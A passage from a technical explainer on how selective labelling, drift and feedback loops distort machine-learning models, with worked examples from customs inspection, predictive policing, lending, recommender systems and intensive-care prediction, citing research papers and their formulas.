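| Frauds caught | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| Precision (share of checked parcels that are fraudulent) | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Recall (share of all fraud caught) | 100% | 40% | No |

The office's own figures do not change. Retraining does not help, because each week adds another 100 labels from the known route. If the office calculated recall from its inspection records, it would get 100 per cent both before and after, because the only frauds in those records are the ones it caught.

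Now suppose the office draws 10 of its 100 checks at random from the 910 parcels that it would otherwise leave unchecked. Each draw has a 90 in 910 chance of hitting a new-route fraud. Over four weeks, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{90}{910}\right)^{40} \approx 0.98.$$

On the known route, those 10 checks would have found six frauds a week. Assigned at random, they find about one, so the office misses roughly five a week that it would have caught. But if the office discovers the new route and moves all its checks there, it will catch 90 frauds a week instead of 60.

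A smaller change is harder to find. If the new route brought only 10 parcels a week, nine of them fraudulent, four weeks of random checks would have about a one in three chance of finding a fraud.

### Scores for cases unlike the training data

A model must extrapolate to score an outlier, such as the first parcel from a new importer or one with an unknown product code, and how it extrapolates depends on its type. A logistic regression with an indicator for each importer has no weight for a new one, so it scores the parcel only on its other features. A decision tree assigns the parcel to whichever branch its software uses for unknown codes and gives it the fraud rate of the old parcels in that branch. Two models that give the same scores to every familiar parcel may score this one differently, and past inspections can't show which score is right.

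If officers do open such a parcel, its label may have too much influence on the retrained model. Suppose an office fits a straight line that relates the chance of fraud to a parcel's weight. Of its 100 training parcels, half weigh 9 kg and half 11 kg, and 20 per cent of each group is fraudulent. The line is flat, so the model gives a 50 kg parcel a 20 per cent chance of fraud. Officers then open one 50 kg parcel, and the office fits the line again by least squares. The new prediction for that weight is

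$$\hat y_{\text{new}} = h\,y + (1-h)\,\hat y_{\text{old}}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2},$$

where $y$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, and $n$, $\bar x$ and the sum include the new parcel. Statisticians call $h$ the parcel's *leverage*. Here it is 0.94. If the parcel is fraudulent, the predicted chance of fraud at 50 kg jumps from 20 to 95 per cent, and if it is clean, the prediction drops to 1 per cent. With a more varied sample, in which half the parcels weighed 5 kg and half 55 kg, the leverage would be about 0.02, and one fraud would raise the prediction only to 21 per cent.

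The clean label is likely to do more lasting damage because, at 1 per cent, officers will stop opening heavy parcels (the hot stove effect).

One odd parcel may also be what Korycki and Krawczyk call a blip, a random event that a model should ignore. But a model that reacts slowly to avoid being misled by blips will also react slowly to real change. Korycki and Krawczyk tested the opposite policy, training a model many times over on its few recent labels, which risks overfitting to them. They found the risk worth taking when labels are very scarce and patterns do not last long, because a model that learns at the normal rate remains badly underfitted. They also paired a model trained this way with an ordinary one and switched between the two.

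A person may judge an odd case better than an automatic rule. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020), by researchers at IBM, proposes showing users the anomalous cases most likely to belong to a new class, to help them work out what has gone wrong with the model. A customs officer who sees three parcels from an unknown importer might recognise a trick that the model has no feature for.

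### What drift detectors measure

A *drift detector* is a procedure that raises an alarm when recent data differ from earlier data. The main families in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) include detectors that track a model's performance, compare distributions, or run hypothesis tests.

Detectors that track performance need the true label of each case soon after the prediction. A classic design is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the model gets case $t$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, let $p_0$ be its usual error rate, and let $\delta$ be a small tolerance. The detector calculates

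$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - p_0 - \delta)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If the error rate rises by $\Delta$, the alarm takes about $\lambda/(\Delta - \delta)$ labelled cases. With $\lambda = 25$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a rise of 0.33, that is 78 cases. ADWIN, a popular alternative, keeps a window of recent errors and looks for a point at which to split it so that the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain.

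Neither CUSUM nor ADWIN would detect the new route. The model's error rate on checked parcels stays at 40 per cent, so CUSUM has no excess errors to add up and ADWIN finds no point where the rate changes. Prati and de Faria point out that such detectors calculate their statistics only from cases with verified labels.

These detectors can also perform poorly when every label arrives. *What Changed?* (2026) tuned several of them to raise no false alarms on data without drift and tested them on SEA, a standard artificial data stream. ADWIN missed 60 per cent of the drifts, and the Page–Hinkley test, a form of CUSUM, missed all of them. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms at every setting.

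A model can also seem to be failing when only the share of fraud has changed. Take a classifier that flags 85 per cent of frauds and clears 85 per cent of honest cases. If half of all cases are fraudulent, its precision is 85 per cent. If the share of fraud falls to 5 per cent, its precision falls to 23 per cent, although the classifier has not changed. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend separately tracking the share of frauds flagged and the share of honest cases cleared, because neither depends on how common fraud is. But an office that checks only the cases its model flags cannot calculate either rate.

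Distribution-based detectors compare the features of recent and earlier cases and need no labels. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's old share $p_i$ with its new share $q_i$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Organisations commonly treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as drift, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). If a route's share of parcels rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the PSI is 0.22, which is high enough to raise an alarm. If the share rises from 5 to 15 per cent, the PSI is only 0.12, although the increase is 10 percentage points rather than 9. In the parcel example, the PSI could reveal the new route if it were calculated from all 1,000 declarations and not just the checked ones, but it could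 not show whether the route carried fraud.

Hypothesis tests calculate how likely a difference between two samples would be if nothing had changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With enough data, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. Solozobov cites work by Eck and colleagues on supply-chain models, in which every such test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. An office that tests 100 features every week at the 5 per cent level should also expect about five false alarms a week.

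A detector that uses only features and scores cannot detect a change in how features relate to outcomes if the features themselves stay the same. Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans from the American lender Lending Club by changing the outcomes and leaving the features as they were. Four monitors, which tracked features, scores and two measures of the model's confidence, gave exactly the same readings as before because their inputs were identical.

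The parcel office would face this problem if the 90 new frauds travelled on an old route with no known fraud and had the usual paperwork. A detector that compared all 1,000 declarations would find no difference, and the error rate on checked parcels would remain 40 per cent. But the 10 random checks would still have a 98 per cent chance of finding a fraud within four weeks.

### Models that adapt before the alarm

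Even with complete labels, retraining can remove the rise in errors that a drift detector needs. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that learns from every new label and replaces trees whose errors rise. A CUSUM detector kept a running sum of the forest's errors above their expected level, and signalled drift if the sum reached a threshold. After a sudden change the errors rose, but the forest soon learned the new pattern, and the errors often fell again before the sum reached the threshold.

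With a threshold of 25, the detector missed 8 per cent of changes that raised the error rate by 0.33 but 96 per cent of those that raised it by 0.50, because the forest adapted faster to larger changes. With a threshold of 50, it detected almost no changes. A threshold of 8 worked much better on clean data but produced too many false alarms once the data contained some noise.

A missed alarm doesn't necessarily harm the model, which may already have recovered, but it matters to people who would have used the alarm to investigate, such as officers looking for a new smuggling method. Minato and colleagues also assume that each true label arrives before the next prediction. A customs model gets labels only from the goods officers open, so it might adapt quickly on familiar routes and not at all elsewhere.

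### Detecting drift with few labels

A sensible compromise is to monitor the features of all cases and request labels when a change looks suspicious. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) does this in two stages. A first test monitors the model's output without labels. If it raises an alarm, the system requests labels for a second test that confirms or rejects it. This saves labels when there is no alarm, but the second test can't catch drift that the first one misses.

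An organisation can also run an error-based detector on whatever labels it collects. *Active learning for data streams* (2023) describes a proposal by Krawczyk and colleagues to do this with the few labels that a learner requests. The way the learner chooses cases to label then affects what the detector can find. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) warns that methods that choose cases for labelling by a particular metric are vulnerable to changes in the data and the model.

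Labels drawn at random give unbiased estimates, but a small sample contains few frauds. In simulations by Prati and de Faria, the share of frauds that a classifier flagged suddenly fell by 20 percentage points. Their main detector detected the drop in 19 per cent of runs when about 25 frauds followed it, and in 85 per cent when about 250 did. The parcel office's random checks find about one fraud a week after the new route opens, so finding 25 would take almost six months. But the office does not need to estimate a rate precisely, because it expected almost no fraud outside the known route. Two or three frauds from the same new route would already be a strong signal.

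Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, designed a method to detect changes that affect only a small region of the feature space. It uses part of the label budget near cases where the model has made large errors and the rest in regions it has not sampled recently. To choose those regions, it divides the space into a grid, proposes cells at random, and accepts each with a probability that grows with the time since the last label there. The researchers prove that no cell stays neglected forever. In one simulated example with a budget of 20 labels per step, the change came at step 30, and by step 38 the labels had concentrated around the affected region.

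They recommend using 20 to 50 per cent of labels on neglected regions and call this the exploration share. But their remaining labels go to places where the model may be wrong, so every label is used to detect drift. A customs office that must also collect duty can't use this range to set its own exploration share. The guarantee also weakens as the number of features grows. With ten features and ten intervals for each, the grid has ten billion cells, and an office can label a cell only if a matching parcel arrives.

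### Labels that arrive late

Customs officers know the result when they open a parcel, but many other organisations have to wait. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay in a real card-fraud system. Only 1 per cent of fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30 per cent within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Solozobov puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud decisions in general and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. A lender may therefore approve a year's worth of loans under a new pattern before the first clear evidence arrives.

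Some labels never arrive. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) describe how this happens at an online business such as Booking.com, where they worked. Such a firm gets labels from its investigators and from outside reports, such as a card issuer's notice that a payment was fraudulent. If the system blocks a purchase automatically, no such notice can follow, so the firm doesn't learn whether the block was right.

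Prati and de Faria compared the effects of late and missing labels in a simulation. Delay alone hardly changed the estimated recall, because the average delay of about 25 cases was short compared with the 100 or so cases the estimate covered. They then let labels arrive for every case the model approved but for only a tenth of those it flagged. The estimate was 0.43 too low, with or without delay, because most of the frauds the model had correctly flagged were missing from the data. Customs data have the opposite bias. Officers verify only the flagged parcels, so recall looks too high.

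The newest labels often come from the most selectively chosen cases. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that takes a weighted average of two classifiers. One trains on older transactions whose labels have had time to arrive, and the other trains on investigators' feedback about recent alerts, which helps it follow drift. But this feedback covers only transactions the system already considered suspicious, so giving it more weight makes the system depend more on its own selections.

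### Retraining on a recent window

A simple response to drift is to retrain regularly on recent data without trying to detect the drift. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that this often works at least as well as using a detector. Whether a detector finds drift depends on which periods it compares. If a route's fraud rate rises steadily from 0 to 40 per cent over 20 weeks, the averages for the two halves are about 10 and 30 per cent. Comparing only the last two weeks would show a difference of about 2 points, which could easily be chance.

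They tested their argument on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect sensors. They retrained an ordinary random forest at fixed intervals, on either recent data or all data so far, and compared it with two forests designed for streams, one of which had built-in drift detectors. When all of them updated on the same schedule, an ordinary forest was the most accurate on every stream. Training on all past data gave the best result on eight streams and training on recent data on three, so discarding old data often reduced accuracy.

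In these tests every label eventually arrived, which is not true of an office that selects its own cases. If such an office keeps only the last $w$ weeks, its training data are

$$X_t = S_{t-w} \cup \dots \cup S_{t-1}.$$

The initial records drop out of the training data after $w$ weeks. If they came from broad or random inspections, the office loses its only labels for the kinds of goods it no longer opens. After a few months, the parcel office would be training its model entirely on the known route. Forgetting can sometimes help because it also erases an unlucky first result, as Denrell and March's finding about poor memory suggests. But those goods return to the top of the ranking only if the model gives unfamiliar goods a high score. It would be safer to discard old labels only for goods that officers still check often, because new labels will replace them.

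A window may also contain no examples of a rare fraud, even if the office explores. If a type of fraud occurs in a share $p$ of parcels, $n$ independent random checks include none of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. With 10 random checks a week and one such fraud per 1,000 parcels, a half-year window has a 77 per cent chance of containing no example, compared with 7 per cent for five years of data. Fraud that comes in bursts is even easier to miss. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, classes that made up about 8 per cent of cases were absent from 58 per cent of 60-case windows because they arrived in bursts. If they had arrived independently, they would have been absent from fewer than 1 per cent.

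## Selections that distort the record or change the population

Suppose 10 per cent of the crates from each of two ports are fraudulent, and inspectors open 90 crates from the first port and 10 from the second. They will find about nine frauds from the first port and one from the second. The fraud rates among opened crates will be about the same, but if the office compares the numbers of frauds, the first port will look nine times as bad, and the office may send even more inspectors there. Every label is correct, but comparing the numbers of frauds ignores how many crates the inspectors opened from each port.

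### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Police software that forecasts crime from counts of past incidents is vulnerable to this error. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the problem with an *urn model*, in which coloured balls represent recorded crimes.

A city has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the area of that colour. A patrol discovers a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ in A and $\lambda_B$ in B. If the officer discovers one, they add another ball of the same colour to the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that the officer patrols A the next day.

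If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles, but not necessarily at one half. If the urn starts with $n_A$ red and $n_B$ black balls, the final share is a random draw from the distribution $\text{Beta}(n_A, n_B)$. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. With 609 red and 379 black balls, the final share will be close to 62 per cent, so an imbalance in the old records becomes permanent. An officer who instead chose the area by tossing a coin every morning would eventually learn that the rates are equal.

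If the rates differ, the next ball added to the urn is red with probability

$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}.$$

Suppose the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and the urn holds equal numbers of each colour. The next ball added is red with probability 47.6 per cent, which is A's true share of the crime. But once the share of red balls has fallen to 47.6 per cent, the officer goes to A less often, and the probability drops to 45.2 per cent. The difference in crime rates counts again each time, on top of the difference in patrols it has already caused. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share of red balls tends to zero, so the officer ends up patrolling only B.

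This can take a long time. Starting from 100 recorded crimes in each area, B's share of patrols reaches 60 per cent on the urn's average path after about 134,000 patrols. One officer would take more than three centuries to make that many, though a large force might do it within months. With crime rates of 10 and 20 per cent, about 48,000 patrols bring B's share to 90 per cent.

Whether this outcome is a failure depends on what the police want. Ensign and colleagues assume that each area should receive patrols in proportion to its crime. An officer who only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible would be right to patrol B every day, as long as the rates stayed the same. But the records would still misrepresent the city, because they would show almost no crime in A.

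### What residents' reports change

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports bring in data from both areas. Let $w$ be the weight that the software gives to crimes discovered on patrol, and $1-w$ the weight it gives to reported ones. Suppose residents report crimes at the true rates. If $x$ is the share of patrols that go to A, an average day adds $\lambda_A(wx + 1 - w)$ to A's count and $\lambda_B(w(1-x) + 1 - w)$ to B's. The urn settles where A's share of these additions equals $x$:

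$$x = \frac{\lambda_A(wx + 1 - w)}{\lambda_A(wx + 1 - w) + \lambda_B(w(1-x) + 1 - w)}.$$

If the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, and the weights are equal, B gets 53.6 per cent of patrols, close to its 52.4 per cent of the crime. If discovered crimes have 90 per cent of the weight at the same crime rates, B gets 62 per cent of patrols. With equal weights and rates of 10 per cent in A and 30 per cent in B, B gets 82 per cent of patrols and has 75 per cent of the crime.

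Reports therefore prevent the complete runaway but leave an error, which is small only when the areas are alike or the software mostly ignores patrol discoveries. Ensign and colleagues point out that forecasts are most useful where areas differ. They also suspect that the assumption about reports makes the results look better than they would in practice, because real reporting varies by area and type of crime.

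### Filtering the discoveries

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose leaves the forecasting software alone and changes its input. After discovering a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball is the other colour. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, this discards 90 per cent of the discoveries in A and 10 per cent of those in B. With $p$ as the chance of a patrol in A, the probabilities of adding a ball are

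$$\text{red: } p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p), \qquad \text{black: } (1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for both colours, so the balls accumulate in proportion to the true crime rates. Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so they need no filtering.

If the two areas have equal crime rates and 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the filter keeps only 18 per cent of discoveries. Weighting each discovery by the inverse of its area's chance of being patrolled would remove the same bias without discarding any data. Neither method can correct the record for an area that officers never visit.

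Ensign and colleagues tested the urn model on data that Lum and Isaac had assembled for Oakland, California, in 2016. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379 incidents, and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. If patrols were allocated in proportion to those estimates, the first area would receive 56.7 per cent of them. In simulations of 1,000 days that used only discovered crimes, its share approached 100 per cent. With the filter, its share approached 56.7 per cent.

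They also simulated PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. The share of patrols varied widely from one simulated year to another without the filter, but with it the share stayed around the correct value, though it was still noisy. In all these tests, they assumed that a patrol discovers crime at the true local rate. If officers search people more aggressively in one area, they will discover more crime per patrol there, and the filter won't remove that bias.

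### Recommendations and the clicks they produce

A recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, can similarly treat exposure as popularity. If the shop shows one product 900 times and another 100 times, and shoppers click on each a tenth of the time, the first gets 90 clicks and the second 10. A system that ranks products by clicks will then show the first even more. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how such loops make popular items increasingly dominant while little-shown items stay obscure. It suggests showing more varied content when the system is uncertain what a user wants, which helps the system learn and spreads exposure more fairly.

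*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated shoppers whose purchases become training data for the recommender. Under most of the recommenders tested, purchases became more concentrated on a small set of products, although individual shoppers bought a wider range than before. To see how both can happen, suppose 100 shoppers each buy two bottles of their favourite wine, and no two share a favourite. If a recommender leads each shopper to replace one bottle with the same bestseller, everyone buys two wines instead of one, but the bestseller accounts for half of all sales. A shop that monitored only the variety in each customer's basket would miss the concentration.

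In this loop, unlike in the urn, the recommendation also influences the outcome, since shoppers may buy a product only because they saw it. Dividing a product's clicks by the number of times it was shown corrects for unequal exposure but can't measure what shoppers would have chosen without recommendations.

### Fraud checks on childcare benefits

Biased selection can do serious harm even before any retraining. In 2021 it emerged that the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration had unlawfully used people's citizenship when it investigated applications for childcare benefit. *Look and You Will Find It* (Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, 2023), drawing on reports by the Dutch data protection authority, recounts that the tax administration's risk model explicitly included Dutch citizenship as a factor. Applicants of other nationalities faced extra manual checks, and officials wrongly accused many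 of them of fraud. The bias was in the choice of features, and the paper does not establish that retraining made it worse. But extra checks on one group produce more recorded fraud in that group, which would seem to justify the checks if the tax administration compared counts.

Weerts and colleagues used a simulation to test whether retraining would make such a bias grow. They took artificial card transactions with a true fraud rate of 10 per cent for both men and women, and trained a model on a distorted sample in which the apparent rate was much higher for one sex. Each day, 3,340 new transactions arrived, analysts checked those with the highest scores, and the model retrained on all the results so far.

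When analysts checked 1 per cent of transactions, the unequal scrutiny increased over the 25 simulated days. When they checked 10 per cent, the checks covered more varied transactions and the model partly corrected itself. The simulated analysts always judged fraud correctly, unlike the Dutch officials, and false accusations recorded as fraud would strengthen the bias.

### When people react to the model

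The crime rates in the urn model stay the same wherever the officer goes, but in many real settings people respond to predictions, so a new model changes the population it was trained to describe. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions *performative*. They write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that results when an organisation uses a model with weights $\theta$. The *loss* $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a case $z$, which includes its features and outcome.

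Retraining on the newest data means choosing

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The new weights suit the population that the old weights produced, but the population changes again once the bank starts using the new weights. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the population it produces returns the same model.

Suppose half of a bank's customers look risky and half look safe. At equal interest rates, 70 per cent of the risky-looking customers and 30 per cent of the safe-looking ones would default. The bank instead charges more interest when predicted risk is higher. Each percentage point by which a prediction is above or below 50 raises or lowers the default rate by 0.2 points, relative to the rate at equal interest. The first model predicts 70 per cent for the risky-looking group, and the resulting interest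 rates raise defaults to 74 per cent. The retrained model predicts 74 per cent, which raises defaults to 74.8 per cent. With further retraining, predictions and outcomes converge at 75 per cent. The final model is accurate, but the bank's own pricing causes five points of the default rate it predicts.

This model is stable but does not have the smallest possible error. If the bank predicted 83 per cent for the risky-looking group and 17 per cent for the safe-looking one, the actual default rates would be about 77 and 23 per cent. The predictions would be exaggerated, but the average squared error would be slightly lower, because more extreme default rates are easier to predict. Minimising error on a population that reacts to predictions can therefore favour a model that widens the difference in default rates between groups.

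Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down under a condition on three quantities. The population's *sensitivity*, $\varepsilon$, limits how far the distribution of cases can move when the weights change by one unit. The loss's *smoothness*, $\beta$, limits how strongly a change in the cases can alter the loss's slope. Its *strong convexity*, $\gamma$, is the least curvature around the minimum, which keeps the best weights from moving far when the data change a little. If $G(\theta)$ is the result of retraining on the population that $\theta$ produces, then for any two sets of weights

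$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below one, every retraining brings the weights closer to a single stable point. In the bank example this ratio is 0.2, so each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds would reduce the gap to about a thousandth of its original size. If the loss also changes only gradually with the data, the stable point lies close to the weights with the smallest possible error.

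Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be congested, and all drivers avoid the road if the predicted chance is at least one half. If the model predicts 1, nobody takes the road, so the retrained model predicts 0. Then everyone takes the road and it jams, so the next model predicts 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the same alternating sequence as a counterexample. Moving the prediction from just below one half to just above it reverses what every driver does, so the population's sensitivity has no finite bound.

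The theory also covers people who change their features to get a better score. A loan applicant might close some credit accounts without becoming more likely to repay, and a smuggler might switch to a carrier that officers rarely check. Retraining may settle on a stable model after smugglers have adapted. But Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same population, so their result does not cover outside causes of drift, such as a new tariff.

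### Reactions combined with missing labels

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the organisation learns every outcome, but a bank learns outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, shows that retraining on these applicants alone can move the model arbitrarily far from the stable point.

The example has only two kinds of applicant. Ninety per cent have $x = -1$ and ten per cent have $x = 1$, and all of them repay. The bank's model uses the same logistic formula as the simulated insurer's, so the predicted chance of repayment is $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, where $\theta$ must lie between 0 and some maximum $B$. The bank accepts applicants with $\theta x \ge 0$. The model can't predict a high chance of repayment for everybody, because raising the prediction for one group lowers it for the other. If the model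 is trained on labels for all applicants, the best choice is $\theta = 0$, which accepts everyone and predicts a 50 per cent chance for each.

But if the bank starts with any positive $\theta$, it accepts only applicants with $x = 1$. They all repay, so retraining on them raises $\theta$ to its maximum. With $B = 5$, the bank then estimates a 99.3 per cent chance of repayment for these applicants and 0.7 per cent for everyone else. It refuses nine-tenths of the applicants who would repay, while its predictions look almost perfect on its own records. $B$ can be arbitrarily large, so $\theta$ can end up arbitrarily far from its correct value. Nobody in this example reacts to the model, so the missing labels alone cause the failure. The example is contrived, and it shows that the error has no general limit, not that errors of this size are typical.

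Their remedy uses the refused applicants' features, which the bank does have, and assumes the worst about the missing outcomes. Suppose the bank knows that a refused applicant's true chance of repaying lies between $l$ and $u$. Let $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ be the model's loss if the applicant would repay and if they would not, and let $\Delta = \ell_1 - \ell_0$. If the true chance is $\alpha$, the expected loss is $\ell_0 + \alpha\Delta$. This is a straight line in $\alpha$, so its highest value is at one end of the interval. The worst-case loss is a smooth upper bound on that value:

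$$\bar\ell = \ell_0 + \log\!\big(e^{\,l\Delta} + e^{\,u\Delta}\big).$$

For example, if the model predicts a 20 per cent chance of repayment and the true chance is between 10 and 40 per cent, the expected logarithmic loss is at most 0.78, and the smooth bound is 1.28. The bank uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and $\bar\ell$ for refused ones, then retrains as before.

Let $\eta = \varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ be the factor from the earlier theorem, and let $\kappa$ be the largest distance between one such update and the update the bank would make with every label. If $\eta < 1$, the distance from the true stable point eventually falls to at most about

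$$\frac{\kappa}{1-\eta}.$$

For logistic regression, $\kappa$ is small if the bank refuses few people or knows their chances of repaying within narrow limits. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the weights would end up within about 0.2 of the stable point. Valdrighi and colleagues prove only that the weights stay near that point, not that they stop moving.

The bank can narrow the limits if similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. Let $L$ be the most that the chance of repayment can change per unit of distance between two applicants' features. If accepted applicants of some type repay 60 per cent of the time, $L$ is 0.15, and a refused applicant is two units away from them, that applicant's chance must be between 30 and 90 per cent. Comparisons with other accepted applicants may narrow this range further.

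Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulated lending market based on FICO credit scores. In each of 400 rounds, the bank scored 100,000 applicants and accepted those it predicted had at least a 50 per cent chance of repaying. Credit scores then rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for the rest, and they changed more for those the model rated highly. The training objective also penalised the model for giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

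The limits for refused applicants narrowed to an average of about 16 to 24 per cent. The final weights were 0.212 from the stable point that a bank with every label would reach, closer than with any other method compared. The average loss was almost the same as that bank's. Training only on accepted applicants left the weights farther from that point. Using the latest three rounds of accepted applicants instead of one made almost no difference, because earlier rounds had much the same gaps.

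In this main test, the simulated bank knew that $L$ was 0.15. A real bank that always uses a strict cut-off cannot learn $L$ from its accepted applicants, because repayment might change abruptly just below the cut-off. It needs expert knowledge or some exploration. When the researchers estimated $L$ from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, they got a cautious 0.287, nearly twice the true value. The distance from the stable point rose to 0.363, but average loss rose by only 0.001, so a modest number of random loans was enough to make the method usable here.

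### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In medicine, acting on a prediction may change the outcome that the model later trains on, whereas opening a crate does not change whether it contained fraud. Suppose a model predicts septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by infection. Out of 100 patients with certain test results, 60 would go into shock without early treatment. The model flags all 100, doctors treat them, and only 20 go into shock. The warnings were correct, but the risk calculated from the records is now 20 per cent.

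If the hospital retrains the model on these records and the model flags only risks above 50 per cent, it will give no warning for the next 100 such patients. If doctors then treat none of them early, 60 will go into shock. Retraining on that group would bring the warning back, and the risk estimate could alternate between high and low, like the traffic prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a victim of its own success, because its warnings look less accurate when the treatment works better.

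Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how acting on a model's predictions changes the data it is retrained on. They varied how often doctors followed the model's predictions of death and how well treatment worked, then retrained the model on the altered outcomes. They kept its sensitivity, the share of deaths it flagged, at 90 per cent. After one retraining, it lost between 9 and 39 per cent of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, and so raised more false alarms.

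Using one model can also distort the data used to train another. When a kidney-injury model had already been in use, a new model that Vaid and colleagues trained to predict death lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, which weakens the connection in the records between early signs of injury and death. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record when a prediction has influenced a patient's care.

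Scotland's health service has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year and that family doctors can use to plan preventive care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth version of the score, trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on the third. If the third version had led doctors to help people with a certain risk factor, the fourth might learn that the factor was harmless. Those people could then lose that help when the fourth version replaced the third.

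They suggest giving doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly reduces accuracy but avoids this underestimate. They present the danger as a possibility, not a measured effect. They also found that a model trained once on 2014 data showed no significant loss of accuracy up to 2017, as long as it received patients' current details. Where patterns are that stable, a health service can reduce the risk by retraining less often.

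Hospitals can also try to calculate what would have happened without the warnings. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) do this in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* by adding back the bad outcomes that treatment prevented. In the septic-shock example, 20 of the 100 flagged patients went into shock, so the model's precision appears to be 20 per cent. If the hospital knows that the extra treatment prevented 40 cases, it can correct the precision to 60 per cent. In simulations where the model raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected precision was off by about 65 per cent of its true value, while the corrected estimates were close to the true value.

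The correction depends on a good estimate of how well the treatment works. Sicker patients often get more treatment, so its effect is hard to measure from ordinary records. A hospital could instead explore by hiding the warnings for a few randomly chosen patients and seeing what happens to them, but Ansari and colleagues warn that this could put those patients at risk once doctors have come to rely on the model.

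Some predictions do harm by making themselves come true. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9 per cent chance, so they don't receive the treatment, and they die. After retraining, the model predicts that no such patients will survive. Its accuracy looks excellent, although some of the patients who died might have lived with treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its accuracy after a hospital adopts it and still harm patients. It also shows that a fall in *discrimination*, a model's ability to rank people who will have an outcome above those who won't, may be a sign that the model is helping patients.

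## Active learning: choosing the cases that teach the most

An office that sets aside some of its checks for exploration still has to decide which cases to explore. Researchers in active learning have developed many rules for this choice. Most assume that every label costs the same and is useful only for improving the model.

Some rules rank a whole batch of cases and select the highest-ranked, as a customs office can do with a week's declarations. Others assess one case at a time and select or skip it immediately, as a factory must when it can test a product only before it leaves the line.

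### Six parcels to choose from

Suppose an office can explore two of the six parcels below. Its model gives higher fraud scores to heavy parcels with a low declared value. The score is $g(w - v)$, where $w$ is the parcel's weight in kilograms minus 5, $v$ is its declared value in hundreds of euros minus 4, and $g$ is the logistic function from the insurance simulation. So far, officers have opened only parcels of about 6 kg and €400. The last column gives each parcel's distance from those, counting €100 as 1 kg.

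| Parcel | Weight | Declared value | Fraud score | Scores from two other models | Distance from checked parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
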